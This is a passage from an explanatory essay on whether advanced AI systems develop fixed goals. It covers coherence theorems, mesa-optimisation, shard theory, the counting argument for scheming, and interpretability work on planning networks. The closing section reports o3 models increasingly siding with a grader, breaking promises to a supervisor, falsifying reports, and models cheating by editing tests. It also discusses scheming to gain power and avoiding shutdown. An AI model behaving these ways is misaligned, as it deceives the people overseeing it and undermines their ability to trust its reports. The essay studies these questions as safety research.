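Her preferences allowed these trades but didn't require them. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg, which she prefers to the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album.

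If she knows which trades are coming and her strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes her act against a preference. Suppose it made her keep the album when she preferred the egg minus a dollar. She would then also prefer the full egg to the album, so both possible results of the first swap would be worse than the egg she started with, and if she had looked ahead she would have kept it.

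No fixed ranking of the three options describes this agent, because what it will accept now depends on what it refused earlier. This makes it similar to a belief-desire-intention agent, whose past commitments limit its present choices. Thornley adds that the best existing money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they fail too if an agent's preferences have gaps. He hopes to use such gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down.

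Shah replied that a coherence theorem is easy to write, and gave one. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch from one state of the world to another, and no loop of switches ever makes it pay overall. Then if it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, somebody would have to pay the agent to go from C to A. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only circular preferences. As Shah acknowledges, an agent with a price for every switch already has no gaps in its preferences.

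*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and Lorell, is the main attempt to show that gaps in an agent's preferences do harm it. Wentworth had earlier argued that they were harmless. Wentworth and Lorell treat an agent with gaps as a committee that makes a trade only if every member agrees. In their example, David and John share a pizza, and strangers occasionally offer to swap it for one with a different topping.

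| Topping | Utility for David | Utility for John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose John and David are choosing a pizza topping, and each can veto a change. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each man gives up his veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same, while pepperoni becomes more likely and mushroom less likely. If 10 percentage points shift from mushroom to pepperoni, each man gains 0.1 units of utility on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to fill them in until it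 is a utility maximiser.

David and John admit that they are oddly inconsistent here, since they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) deals with agents that plan ahead throughout. At each point, such an agent rules out any otherwise acceptable plan that is worse than another acceptable plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. If David and John knew that a pepperoni offer would follow the anchovy offer, they could accept the anchovy and never be left with mushroom, without needing a contract.

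But an agent that keeps honouring its past choices might gradually lose the gaps in its preferences and end up acting like a maximiser. Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will go, but it could just as well have chosen the water. Petersen also shows that the agent may fill in some of its gaps when options appear that it had never considered, but only up to a fixed limit. A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this merely moves the whole process to the start, when the agent picks its plan. That seems a fair description of the mule's walk, but to know whether the mule prefers hay, we would need to know what it would do in another barn.

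The defence of gaps is weakest when agents don't know what trades they will be offered, and real agents seldom do. An agent that has turned down both the egg and the album may later have only slightly worse versions of each to choose from, and Thornley's policy would forbid both. He would blame any loss on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. That is reasonable if the question is whether the agent is rational, but less reassuring if the question is which agents will do well. Bales, who asks only how AI will behave, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds.

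### Does a capable system need to be unexploitable?

Bales's main quarrel is with step 2. Consider a company board with three directors who decide by majority vote:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a board of three directors decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then has circular preferences, like the agent that lost 3, although each director's preferences are consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still use majority voting, so either the danger of losing money this way is small or majority voting has advantages that outweigh it.

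Inconsistent preferences may pose little danger to an agent, partly because they only cost it money if someone takes advantage of them. That person has to know the preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to offer. An exploiter also has easier methods, such as lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market, which work just as well on a perfect maximiser.

Making an AI's preferences consistent also has disadvantages. The work could have gone into making the AI better at finance instead. Checking every choice against every other takes a huge amount of computation, unless the AI describes the world very coarsely. And an AI with circular preferences may not want to fix them when it designs its own successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to replace C with A, which is worse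 by its designer's preferences.

Someone could answer that a money pump doesn't need an exploiter. A robot that prefers the lift to the stairs, the stairs to the ramp and the ramp to the lift could run down its battery by switching between them. Bales grants this, but notes that it only gives a reason to avoid the loops that tend to arise without an exploiter. His weaker conclusion is that concern about exploitation will push AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet or where somebody is likely to exploit them. This is close to Grace's position and much easier to defend than step 2. A more recent essay, *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, goes further and rejects the ideal of one coherent ranking of good and bad, which it traces back to Socrates and Plato.

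### Three different conclusions

Part of the dispute comes from confusing three claims about an advanced AI: that a utility function describes its behaviour, that it has a utility function stored inside it, and that its utility function stays the same over time.

Money-pump arguments support only the claim that an advanced AI's behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function. If an AI cares about outcomes and meets people who would exploit it, it has a reason to get rid of circular preferences, and perhaps also to fill gaps where it doesn't rank two options. If the utility function can be defined over complete histories, any behaviour maximises some such function, so the claim needs no support.

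None of these arguments shows that an AI will have a utility function stored inside it. The Q-learner in the lobby, for example, made consistent choices without storing a separate reward function. Bales sets the question aside because the answer doesn't change predictions about behaviour. Omohundro did expect a self-improving system to write down its goals, but he expected it to do so to protect them from accidents, not because of money pumps.

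The axioms don't require preferences to stay the same over time either. Somebody who buys ice cream every summer and soup every winter isn't being exploited, and an unchanging utility function that mentions the season describes their changing wants well. A money pump can exploit some changing preferences. If an agent prefers A to B on odd days and B to A on even days, and pays 1 for each swap, it will be 10 poorer after ten days. But an agent that disliked the expense could learn not to pay for swaps it was about to reverse.

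Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists learning checkers is a stronger reason to expect a constant goal, but his argument starts with an agent that already has a goal. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) argues against assuming that advanced systems have unchangeable final goals. If they don't, the post suggests, the reasons to survive and gain resources may affect them very differently from how Omohundro and Bostrom described, or not at all.

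## Why would training produce a separate and unchanging goal?

In the classical designs, a person wrote down the objective. Someone typed in the goal formula for STRIPS, and Hutter's formula for AIXI includes a sum of rewards. To make a neural network, developers choose a training objective, such as the number of parcels that reach the right room, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the network's millions or billions of parameters so that its behaviour scores better. This procedure doesn't write a goal into the network. The trained network might store a destination separately from its knowledge of the building, or it might have learned something closer to a fixed list of directions.

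Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the best-known account of how a network could acquire a goal anyway. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible networks, but most of the networks it finds do no searching themselves. If a network did search, there would be two objectives, the base objective that training uses to select the network and the "mesa-objective" that the network uses to select its actions ("mesa" is Greek for "below").

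Their example of a mismatch is a network that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. During training, it scores equally well whether it looks for doors or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

### Why search might pay

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, one for each time a search halves the remaining possibilities. Training can spend its bits on tuning a network's habits, or on building a network that searches for itself. Tuning has to be spread over every situation the network will meet, while a search works entirely on the situation at hand. Suppose there are N situations, each needing a completely different response. If training has P bits to spend, and it takes f(x) of them to build a network that can do x bits of searching, then each situation gets

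(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training does best with the x that makes this largest. To see how the balance shifts, take P = 1,000 and an invented cost of f(x) = x²:

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per situation | Total | Total with no search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 1 |

Habits account for nearly all of the performance when there are ten situations, and search adds little, but habits are almost useless when there are a thousand. This result depends heavily on the assumption that situations have nothing in common. If habits carried over from one situation to the next, tuning would look much better.

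Another argument is that training tends to favour simple networks, and a program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. Training might therefore produce the general maze-solver even if the network only ever sees one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues also list several pressures against learning to search. Searching takes time, so a penalty on slow networks favours habits worked out in advance. Training moves by small improvements, so if half a search procedure is no better than none, training may never reach a whole one. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, can be done perfectly with a few rules and without search. But in 2019 they thought that a network trained to play chess well, without a search program around it, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The chess transformers that now play at about master strength are a partial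 test of this, and there is some evidence that such networks look ahead.

Even if both arguments for search are right, they support only part of the fixed-objective picture. A maze-solver that takes the exit's location as an input is about as short as one that always heads for the same exit, and it is more useful if the exit moves. STRIPS worked this way, combining a general search with a goal that changed with every run. Pressure towards general search is therefore a reason to expect that the search will be separate from any particular goal, but not that one goal will stay fixed. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether this is true.

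### How several aims might become one

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered nostalgebraist's question about fixed goals by describing Yudkowsky's view as he understands it. On that view, a system's goals are unstable at first, but training or the system's changes to itself make them more stable over time, because a system that consistently pursues the same goals affects the world more than one whose goals keep changing.

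Bensinger gives the example of Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, so human Alice will chain up the werewolf or cure herself once she can. Or the two could agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, which both would prefer to repeatedly undoing each other's work. Both versions would like Alice's aims to stop changing, though they disagree about which aims should win.

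In one account by Yudkowsky, the paperclips come from training, and nobody asks for them. Developers train a system for some ordinary purpose, perhaps obeying orders safely, and it learns a criterion that correlates with reward during training. As the system modifies itself, this criterion settles into a fixed utility function over its model of the world. The best arrangement of matter under that function might happen to be a tiny molecule shaped like a paperclip.

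An agent that already has a fixed goal would protect it, as Omohundro's chess robot does when it resists learning checkers. Nostalgebraist accepted this from the start but objected that it doesn't explain how an agent would come to have such a goal. Bensinger tries to explain this.

The argument applies only to a system that can foresee its later aims, treat them as rivals and act against them. The werewolf is a convenient example because her aims are so opposed to Alice's. Nostalgebraist describes a child who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen, and research on the theory of spin glasses, a kind of magnetic material, at thirty. The child wouldn't have understood the physicist's interests, but had no reason to prevent them. People do sometimes bind their future selves, but most live with changing and conflicting aims all their lives without merging them into one.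 A defender can fairly reply that an AI might be able to edit its own program, unlike people, who can't edit their own brains. But the argument is then about what a system does after training has made it very capable, and gives much less reason to expect the same of the system that training first produces.

### People as a counterexample

Writers on AI risk often cite how far humans outstripped other apes as a preview of what AI might do. Nostalgebraist answers that humans did this without a wrapper structure, meaning a fixed goal that is separate from the rest of the mind and directs it. People let their goals change and often welcome the change, which a wrapper would try to prevent.

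People expect a wrapper partly because an intelligent agent can connect very different activities. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which pays for a rented car, which gets the driver to a shop that sells milk. Nostalgebraist agrees that people can reason like this about almost anything. But somebody who plans these steps needn't have an overall goal that the milk serves. People can plan this way for whatever they want at the time, and next week they may want something unrelated.

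The follow-up essay, *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, says that wrappers arise when people build them on purpose. Its example is AlphaZero, a network placed inside a search program built only to win. Nostalgebraist adds that the network plays well even without the search, and takes this as further evidence that wrappers aren't inevitable. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, though, removing the search lowered AlphaZero's rating by about 480 to 690 points. The wrapper helped a great deal, but a game with exact rules and an agreed final score is about as favourable a setting as a wrapper could have.

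A system with loose and changing aims might also build a wrapper itself, because a machine whose goal never changed would use the universe more efficiently. Nostalgebraist's essay gives a reason to doubt this. A powerful optimiser tends to push everything to extremes, so it is dangerous to anyone whose aims differ even slightly from its goal. That would include a system that expected its own aims to keep developing.

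### What reward does to a network

The AI researcher Alex Turner attacked a different part of the picture in 2022. Many people assumed that a system trained with reward would come to want reward. Turner argued that reward shapes a network and needn't become its aim. One simple rule for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and rewards determine how it changes, makes this easier to see. After the system takes action a in situation s and gets reward r, the rule changes the network's parameters θ by

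α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in situation s, and α is a small number that controls the size of each change. The reward r only multiplies the change, so a reward of 2 changes the network twice as much as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 doesn't change it. The network doesn't need to receive r as an input or represent it.

In Turner's example, a robot trained to pick up rubbish might learn something like "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, run grabbing routine 642". *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses this as an example of a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside an AI that certain situations can activate and that influences what the AI does. Reward strengthens the pattern, but the pattern isn't about reward, or even about having a clean floor.

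An AIXI robot may work out that pressing the customers' green button would bring it reward, and try it. A network trained by the rule above won't tend to press the button if it never did so in training, because no update made pressing more likely. It might know that the button brings reward and still not press it. If it had bumped into the button by accident in training, the update would have made bumping into it more likely. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward evaluates.

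Reward can also strengthen things it doesn't measure. Suppose 40% of a system's answers are polite, and that for some unrelated reason polite answers are right 60% of the time and others 40%. The grader checks only whether an answer is right. If answers of each kind become more common in proportion to their success, the polite share after one round is

0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.5

so politeness has spread without anyone rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. It includes a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The chance of reward depends only on a response's hidden quality, and a trait that goes along with quality can spread even though it never affects the reward.

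Turner and Quintin Pope developed this into "shard theory", in which a person or a trained system has many values, or shards, each of which influences decisions only in some situations. Turner thinks a parent's love for a child, even if the parent calls it unconditional, is active only when the parent is thinking of someone with enough in common with the child they came to love. If a machine turned the child's mind into Napoleon's, the parent might find that their love had been conditional.

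Pope describes how such values could change without any of them being overthrown. Someone with ordinary moral values, such as kindness and not stealing, has to choose between charities, and those values don't help much. They consider adopting utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible. But some of its implications for stealing and kindness conflict with their older values. So they adjust utilitarianism, limit it to decisions about charity, or reject it.

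Pope partly agrees with Bensinger. He thinks sufficiently rational values would bargain their way to a joint policy that looks like maximising a utility function, much as Wentworth and Lorell's two pizza eaters would. But Pope thinks the values can renegotiate whenever the system meets something new, while Bensinger expects a system to defend its goal once that goal is settled.

### Is a goal a thing or a summary?

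Part of this disagreement is about what a goal is. In a 2024 essay, Nora Belrose and Pope called the two positions goal realism and goal reductionism. Goal realism holds that a goal is a distinct thing inside a system that directs its behaviour, like the address in the delivery robot's register. Goal reductionism holds that a goal is a summary of patterns in behaviour that come from many smaller parts, as when we say that the robot with a printed sheet "wants" to get to room 214. Hubinger and colleagues have terms for both kinds of goal. A mesa-objective is a goal in the realist sense, and a behavioural objective is the one that a system's behaviour appears to pursue. They note that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

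Belrose and Pope were answering a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to do it. One of the arguments he examined goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal.
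2. An AI with almost any long-term goal could behave well in training as a way of getting power.
3. So there are many more schemers than non-schemers that do well in training.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary networks. A network trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs could label 100 new ones in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, about 10³⁰, and all but a tiny fraction of these get many wrong. Counting would lead us to expect networks to fail on new photographs, but they usually do well.

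Evan Hubinger answered that they should have counted programs instead of behaviours. A program that memorises its training photographs needs most of its length to store the answers. A program that uses a general rule needs less, and the rest of its length can be anything, so far more programs of a given length use the rule. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks do well on new photographs. Carlsmith himself made only the looser argument that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it.

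Hubinger's reply repairs the counting, but doesn't show that goals are the right things to count. The argument assumes that a system has a place for a goal, and counts the goals that could go there. Belrose and Pope doubt that there is such a place. A network with a separate goal has to work out each time that good behaviour serves that goal, a step which a network that simply has the good behaviour skips. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point about penalties on slow networks. Carlsmith also allowed that trained systems may be "messy", with no clean division between a goal and the machinery that pursues it, and that some of the arguments depend on a clean division.

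Realists have a good reply for systems that take on a new goal with every request. An assistant that books flights in the morning and repairs software in the afternoon needs something inside it that holds the current request and directs its abilities towards it. But the user sets that goal, and it changes with the next request, so this is weak evidence that the assistant also has an underlying goal that never changes.

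Even if reductionism is right, a system is also dangerous if "tries to avoid being switched off" predicts its behaviour well, whether or not that aim is a separate part of it. A system whose aims kept shifting would still find money and computing power useful for most of them. The dispute matters more for how people can reduce the danger. Realists can hope to find the goal inside the system and read it. Reductionists expect that people will have to change behaviour one situation at a time, but they don't expect a single hidden error to determine everything the system does.

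Some positions fall in between. A cognitive pattern in Betley's sense is a real computation inside the system, but it may be active only in certain situations, and a system can have thousands of them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly treats motivations as internal features that come between a model's inputs and its choice of each word, without claiming that the model feels desires.

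### What varied training favours

If training strengthens whatever patterns go along with reward, its effect depends on which patterns those are. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a small mathematical model, examines when training would favour reasoning about reward itself. A network could score perfectly without the idea of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation. The essay hypothesises that a network is less likely to succeed without that idea as training becomes more varied.

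Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. At first, 1% of a system's attempts involve thinking about how the work will be graded, and those attempts succeed 80% of the time. The rest rely on ordinary habits, which succeed 40% of the time at first and improve with practice until they also reach 80%. After each round, each way of thinking becomes more common in proportion to its success. With one training environment, practice improves the habits by 10 percentage points a round. With ten environments and the same total amount of practice, each environment gets a tenth of it, and the habits improve by 1 point a round. Thinking about the grader works equally well in every environment.

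| After ten rounds | One environment | Ten environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success of ordinary habits | 80% | 50% |
| Share of attempts that think about the grader | 5% | 78% |

With one training environment, the habits catch up before thinking about the grader has spread very far, but with ten they don't have time. *Physics of RL* models both kinds of skill as improving and partly carrying over between environments, and finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win. The model assumes that thinking about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills. It also treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at the task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker, which is probably unrealistic, as the essay acknowledges.

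In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so researchers can test arguments they had mostly made in words. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

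This is the most precise reason so far to expect training to produce something like a single aim that directs a system's behaviour across very different tasks. But arithmetic also works across environments, as one reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, and so does checking one's work, and neither is a goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally, and calls it far from certain that any of them will arise. Experiments have also given conflicting results. Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of growing reward-seeking over one training run, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in an open model.

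Varied training also doesn't have to produce a single, fixed strategy. Developers now alternate between many training objectives, and *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* distinguishes three possible results: a generalist that copes with all of them, a system that behaves differently depending on which environment it thinks it is in, and a system whose strategy keeps changing as the training does. The result depends on how easily the system can tell the environments apart and how much pressure it is under to use the same circuits for all of them. A system that can easily tell a coding test from a customer's question has less need for a goal that covers both.

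## What has been found inside trained systems?

Researchers can check some of these arguments on real networks. They can study a network's activations, the numbers it computes while handling an input, or change something in its surroundings and watch what it does. So far they have found much clearer signs of world models and plans than of goals.

### A world model in the agent's choices

Many capable agents are model-free, meaning they have no built-in world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must still have learned the information a world model would contain if it can reach a wide enough range of goals.

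Their theorem covers agents that take a goal as an input, as STRIPS did. A goal is a list of conditions to meet in order, such as reaching the lift and then room 214, or a choice between several such lists. A goal's depth, n, is the length of its longest list. The agent can be imperfect. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability q, this agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where δ is its failure rate.

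Suppose a stiff door opens 7 times in 10 when the delivery robot pushes it. Someone can find this number from the robot's choices alone by giving it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times, or turn right, then push it ten times and have it open more than k times. The turn doesn't affect the door, but the robot has to turn before it pushes, so the turn shows which result it treats as more likely.

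| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A good robot switches from right to left at k = 7, and 7 out of 10 is the door's true rate. Anyone who repeats this for every action in every situation recovers the whole world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each probability p is at most

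√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 gives an estimate within about 0.07 of the truth if it can handle goals of depth 101, and within about 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one gives an estimate within about 0.07 at depth 1,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand times, the error allowed at depth 101 is nearly five times its probability, so a capable agent's choices needn't reflect rare accidents at all.

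The theorem also doesn't cover agents that only need an immediate result. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can recover anything about the probabilities from such agents, because they could construct one that stays optimal whatever a given probability is. If a robot only has to pick the better of two doors, its choice doesn't show whether the chosen door opens nine times in ten or one time in ten.

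They tested the method on agents in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and required the agent to be good at far fewer goals than the original proof did. A robot that tossed a coin for its first turn would succeed half the time at every either-or goal above, which is at least half as often as the best robot, but its turns would reveal nothing. Cifuentes's theorem for random agents therefore requires a failure rate below one half.

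These results cover new goals in unchanged surroundings, while Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem covered changed surroundings, which require more knowledge. If the corridor lights always go off when a door locks, the robot can reach all its goals without knowing whether the lights control the lock, but it needs that knowledge once somebody changes the wiring.

The theorem is relevant to only one of the five features, the separation of the objective from the world model, and only weakly. Like the earlier theorem, it doesn't show that a separate part of the agent holds the information or that the agent plans with it. (AIQI, the idealised agent that only predicts its own returns, isn't a counterexample, because it pursues one reward and doesn't take new goals.) The theorem also gives no reason to expect an unchanging goal, since the agents it covers pursue whatever goal they are given.

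### Plans in a box-pushing network

To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to look inside it. Several teams have done this with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks are model-free, but they do three rounds of internal computation before each move and carry their activations over from one move to the next.

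Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes, which are simple formulas that estimate one fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square of the board, whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes from both ends at once, and when one ran into a problem, it often replaced it with a longer one that worked. The routes became more accurate when the network had to wait five moves before starting.

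A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the network took the short route. They then changed its activations so that the squares on the short route carried the pattern for "never" and the start of the long route carried the pattern for the correct direction. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of the same size using random patterns.

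| Layer edited | Player goes the long way | Random edit | Box goes the long way | Random edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at the research group FAR.AI studied the same type of network on harder levels. They could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Their edits also redirected the network, but when they stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. The network sometimes walked in circles before a push that it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so, which suggests that it was using the extra time to plan.

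They distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which they defined as producing several plans, estimating how good each one is and picking the best. They found no such estimates in the network and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search.

A year later the group published a more detailed account, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that the network keeps its plan in 59 "path channels". Each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board, and a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the network's other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%.

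The connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time. They amount to a partial world model because they encode, for example, where a box ends up when it is pushed right. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it. If two routes compete for a box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. This process is closer to search than what the 2024 paper found.

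The 2025 paper concludes that this network is what Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective. It also reports a small mismatch between the network's objective and the training objective. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, but the numbers in the path channels don't account for length. The network chooses short routes only because they connect a box to its target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

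This is the best evidence that training can produce planning without anyone building it in, and the plan largely controls the network's moves. But the network doesn't fit the fixed-objective picture well, because it has nothing like STRIPS's goal formula, a separate objective that someone could delete and replace. Its preference for putting boxes on targets is spread across the connections that start routes at targets, which also work out where a push will lead.

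### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

The strongest evidence on whether a plan controls a network's behaviour comes from chess. Researchers can study Leela Chess Zero's network as it picks moves without the program's usual search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) gave the network about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network couldn't. A probe could read the network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

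They also replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where a piece would land two turns later had an effect large enough to cut a 50% probability of the right move to 13%. Doing it to the most sensitive of the unrelated squares would have cut it only to about 37%. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and processes more than one line of play, though how far ahead depends heavily on the position.

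However, the network sometimes finds the right move and then plays a worse one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a losing or weaker one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

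The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results, and the network's second output, which predicts who will win, rated the right move above the one it played in 97.0% of cases. The problem was in the late layers, which increasingly favoured safe moves. Most of the winning moves were sacrifices, checks or captures, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safe play, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

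This bears on whether the objective controls the network's behavior. Safe play is usually good chess, so training could be expected to produce a preference for it, but here the preference overrode a calculation that had already found a win. The delivery robot's bumper switch overrides its planning in a similar way, except that nobody designed the network's override, and its effect is a mistake by the standard the network was trained on.

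### Does a language model aim at its grader?

Researchers have decoded plans from inside small networks. With large language models, they mostly infer goals from behaviour, so a goal they report may only summarise what the model does.

The most careful recent study is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It tests the prediction that training makes models aim for whatever the grader (the automated process that scores their work) will reward. A model that aims for a high score and one that aims to help the user behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful work. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the model believe that getting a high score and helping the user required different behavior.

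Researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training. They trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and forum threads. One copy's documents described a world where the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and another's described the reverse. If each copy uses the quotation marks that the grader rewards in its documents, then beliefs about the grader affect what the model does. Putting the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model may recognise that as a test.

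The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's, because in early trials, models that read about only one authority's preference tended to assume that the others shared it. A model trying to please users would then also have followed the grader.

The researchers did this for three points of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European law. On average over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, whichever authority opposed it. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

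A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
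| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained, each to please one known authority. It usually identified the right one, though the model trained to please users still seemed to favour the grader on three of four tests. They also tried the method on models that Redwood Research had rewarded during training for passing tests, and that had learned to cheat by editing those tests. On one point of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

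This is good evidence that one consideration came to influence o3's behaviour across different tasks, which bears on whether a system has a single objective that controls what it does. But the evidence covers only one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents a good deal before the method worked. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary between kinds of task, so a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

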